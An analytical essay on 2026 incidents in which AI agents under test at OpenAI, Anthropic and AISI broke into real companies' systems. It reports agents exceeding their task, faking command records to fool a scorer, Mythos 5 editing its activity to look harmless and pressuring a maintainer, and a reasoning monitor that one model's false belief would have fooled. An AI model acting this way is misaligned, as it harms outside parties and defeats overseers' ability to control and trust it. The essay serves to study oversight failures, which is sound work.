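These weaknesses did not protect anyone. If OpenAI's agents had understood the scoring, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. Morris and colleagues suggest that uneven systems are less likely to escape human control. Their argument works best for missing skills, which make a harmful plan more likely to fail, whereas poor judgement can make an agent more likely to start one. But better understanding alone would not have been enough, because many of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task and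 joined anyway.

### Attempts to deceive

OpenAI's agents were mostly clumsy at hiding what they did. They learned to make the record show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contain such fakes. The detected fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people, and they did not alter their written reasoning, which openly described their plans. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed better fakes.

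In AISI's test, when someone publicly challenged Mythos 5's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer still refused the code. In experiments, AI has changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, but this maintainer had a reason to be suspicious and could inspect the code. This is one case, and AISI warns that several of the agent's attempts came close to succeeding.

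Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own incidents. But one of its monitors, an AI that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. Still, an AI that reasons its way to a convenient false belief might get past some kinds of oversight without being a skilled liar.

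### How people found out and regained control

| | How the organisation found out | Time before it did | How the activity ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security alert on 19 July | 11 days after the agents set up their main message board | OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the research model |
| Anthropic | Search of old records | Up to about seven months | The runs had apparently finished by themselves |
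| AISI | Alert about unusual data leaving its systems | About three days | AISI ended all runs within an hour |

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In early July, after the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage, staff rebuilt the system the agents were using and unknowingly wiped their messages. The leaders handling the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents soon had a new message board.

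Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The attack had largely died down by then because many of the agents had stopped running at the same moment the day before, probably for a reason unrelated to Hugging Face's defences. It is therefore unclear how well the company would have coped if all the agents had kept running.

Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

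For several days, agents broke into real companies without people directing or stopping them. These agents misunderstood their task, trusted one another too easily and left a detailed record of their plans. People can evidently lose control of AI in one place, for a while, without AI being better than them at everything.

People also regained control, quickly in AISI's case. Uuk and colleagues describe a classification in which loss of control is "strict" only when the harm is both severe and hard to stop. None of these incidents came close to meeting that definition.

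The recovery is less reassuring because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to stay free. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An AI trying to escape would need to recognise that people had noticed it, and these agents were poor at that.

Egan reports that Hinton, who found the incidents "somewhat scary", expects AI to become better at escaping as it gets smarter. AI may well become more capable of escaping, but it won't necessarily try more often. Anthropic simulated its most serious incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

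### Incidents missing from the record

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which large developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. Anthropic describes a case outside testing in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer to make him accept its code, which he had rejected.

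Nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected Claude's intrusions, and Anthropic looked for them only because OpenAI had disclosed its own case.

Known incidents also give a distorted picture of what AI can do, because people are less likely to notice well-hidden actions. Suppose agents hide their actions well in half of all incidents, and people notice 10% of those incidents and 80% of the rest. Agents would then have hidden their actions poorly in about nine out of ten known incidents, compared with half of all incidents. The poor concealment in the July 2026 cases is therefore weak evidence that AI agents in general are bad at hiding their actions.

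Wider searches can reduce this problem. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about, which makes it less likely that many similar incidents remain hidden at Anthropic. But Claude closely read the 9.2 million records that the first scan had flagged, and it could have been misled by the same kind of reasoning that fooled the monitor. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also reviewed about 40,000 of its old records.
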